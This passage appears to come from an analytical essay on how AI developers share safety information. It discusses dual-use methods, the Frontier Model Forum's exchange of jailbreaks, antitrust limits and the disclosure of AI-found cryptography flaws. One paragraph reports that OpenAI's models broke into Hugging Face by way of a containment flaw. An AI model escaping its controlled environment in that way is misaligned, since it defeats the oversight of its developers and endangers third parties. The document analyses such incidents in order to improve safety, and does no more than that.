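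This is a good reason to treat the two kinds of work differently, but some methods belong to both. In 2022, OpenAI researchers trained models on people's rankings of answers, partly to make the models safer and more truthful (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*). People preferred the answers of the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter model to those of GPT-3, which was more than 100 times as large. The paper was about making models follow human intentions, but it therefore also showed how to make a much more useful product.

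Bostrom's distinction still works for such methods if developers consider what each recipient could do with them. A better way to train refusals adds little to a rival's capabilities, but a better method for grading answers could be used to train a model to refuse dangerous requests or to write attack code. Publishing it therefore helps everyone who trains models, whatever their aims.

The same approach works for other kinds of information.

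| Information | Who gains | Who could be harmed |
|---|---|---|
| Safety methods | Developers that use them, and the public | The public, if attackers learn how to get around a filter |
| Test results | Developers of similar models, buyers and governments | The public, if the results include working instructions |
| Incidents | Developers that could make the same mistake | The company that reports, through lawsuits or lost customers |
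| Software flaws | The software's makers and users | The same users, if attackers learn of a flaw before the fix |
| Training recipes | Competitors and researchers | The developer that paid for the research, and the public if the recipe creates a dangerous ability |

Open and closed developers can learn the most from information about each other's incidents. In August 2026, OpenAI published a report on its models' break-in at Hugging Face and acknowledged that it could have reacted sooner to prevent it, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Zhipu also trains models on hacking tasks in controlled environments, so a flaw that let OpenAI's models out could matter to Zhipu too. Learning how to fix such a flaw could help Zhipu contain its GLM models without making them better at hacking.

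### The Frontier Model Forum

Developers exchange information privately mainly through the Frontier Model Forum, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft founded in 2023. In March 2025 its members signed a voluntary agreement to share information about serious risks. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* names six participants: Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

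Members can share three kinds of information:

- weaknesses in models, such as jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting past safeguards;
- threats, such as signs that someone is trying to steal a model;
- dangerous capabilities, such as help with biological weapons or hacking.

Under the agreement, a member that receives such information may use it only for safety and security, for example to test its own model or improve a filter. This restriction is meant to solve the problem of methods with two uses.

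In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reported that members had exchanged collections of jailbreaks, security vulnerabilities and safety protocols. They had also used shared information to develop tests and guidance for biology and hacking requests that could be harmless or dangerous. The Forum says the exchange has led to concrete improvements but has not published enough detail for outsiders to judge how large those improvements were.

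Forum members Meta, OpenAI, Google and Amazon have all published weights. But DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, Zhipu, Mistral, Nvidia and Ai2 are not members. The Forum planned to try sharing with other frontier companies, which could include some of these.

Some of this information would help open developers more than the rest. A list of new jailbreaks could help Zhipu train stronger refusals, but details of how Anthropic spots suspicious accounts are of little use for a model that people run privately. Closed developers would benefit too, because jailbreaks that work on an open model may also work on theirs.

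Some exchange happens outside the Forum. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models and published the results. The Decoder's *Anthropic teams up with OpenAI for security tests* reports that Anthropic found OpenAI's o3 better aligned than its own models, but GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 easier to misuse. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* explained the company's defences so that others could build on them. Because the post is public, the developers OpenAI was defending against could learn from it too.

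### Competition law and national rivalry

Competitors who agree to act together risk breaking antitrust law, which is meant to stop companies from fixing prices or restricting supply. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* argues that uncertainty about the law deters useful cooperation. In late 2024, US regulators withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors, and company lawyers often advise caution.

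In April 2026, Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* reported that the three companies were sharing information through the Frontier Model Forum to detect distillation. But Chris Meserole, who runs the Forum, later told Congress that members had been cautious even about discussing detection and had not discussed countermeasures. Each company sees only its own traffic, so a distiller that spreads its requests over several services may look like an ordinary customer to each.

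Privacy protections are another obstacle. CNAS notes that US law limits when companies can disclose customers' communications, and that cloud companies promise not to show customers' prompts to the model's developer. It suggests that companies share coded fingerprints of suspicious prompts, which show a match without revealing the text.

Two senators and two representatives introduced a bill on 23 July that would protect companies that cooperate on certain AI security risks. It covers distillation by China and three other countries, help with weapons, and loss of control over AI. Companies could even agree to delay a model if they notified the Justice Department first. They would have to prove they acted in good faith and only to reduce the risks. The Just Security article says abuse is very unlikely, but its writers work with an institute that advised on the bill.

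The protection for joint delays deserves more scrutiny. If the largest closed developers agreed to withhold a model from everyone but selected partners, they could slow distillation, but small companies that need the model would also have to wait. An agreement to share jailbreaks carries much less of this risk because it does not limit what anyone can buy.

The bill would not bring Chinese open developers into the exchange, since it treats China mainly as a source of the threat. American companies also have reasons to keep some information from firms they accuse of fraud. Developers can more easily share basic safety methods and lessons from incidents in public, where they do not have to trust whoever reads them. Chinese developers already contribute some of this. Zhipu, for example, helped write its risk framework for open models and opened a website for software flaws.

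### The cryptography findings

Two discoveries in 2026 show that how much a developer should share can depend on the consequences. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two attacks that researchers had found with Mythos Preview. One greatly weakened HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. The other was a new attack on a reduced version of AES, the most widely used block cipher. Neither affected systems in use, so Anthropic could publish the details without helping criminals.

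Publication was also useful because governments and companies were replacing older cryptography, so experts could reject a weak proposal before people depended on it. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted by Willison (2026), thought this was an ideal time for AI to become good at finding such weaknesses.

On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) jointly announced that their researchers had separately found flaws in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said there was no immediate threat to the public. They had reported the flaws to the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when.

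The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) reports that the two companies restricted access to their findings and named no affected algorithm. *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they will not publish their methods. Both companies plan to move their own systems to newer cryptography, based on different mathematics, by mid-2027.

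Keeping the methods secret makes more sense here than for an ordinary software flaw. A software company usually needs the details to write a fix, but the replacement for the affected cryptography already exists. A bank can start switching without knowing how the attack works, while an attacker needs that knowledge. Knowing which algorithm is affected would still help the bank replace its most exposed systems first.

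The secrecy creates a problem for open-weight developers. Two companies found these flaws independently with unreleased models, and open models usually catch up within months. A developer that wanted to check whether its next model could find the same flaws would not know exactly what to test for, and it could publish the weights without realising that it was giving everyone this ability. A government institute that knew the findings could run the test without revealing them, but Zhipu or DeepSeek would have to give an unreleased model to the US government or to another institute it trusted with the findings.
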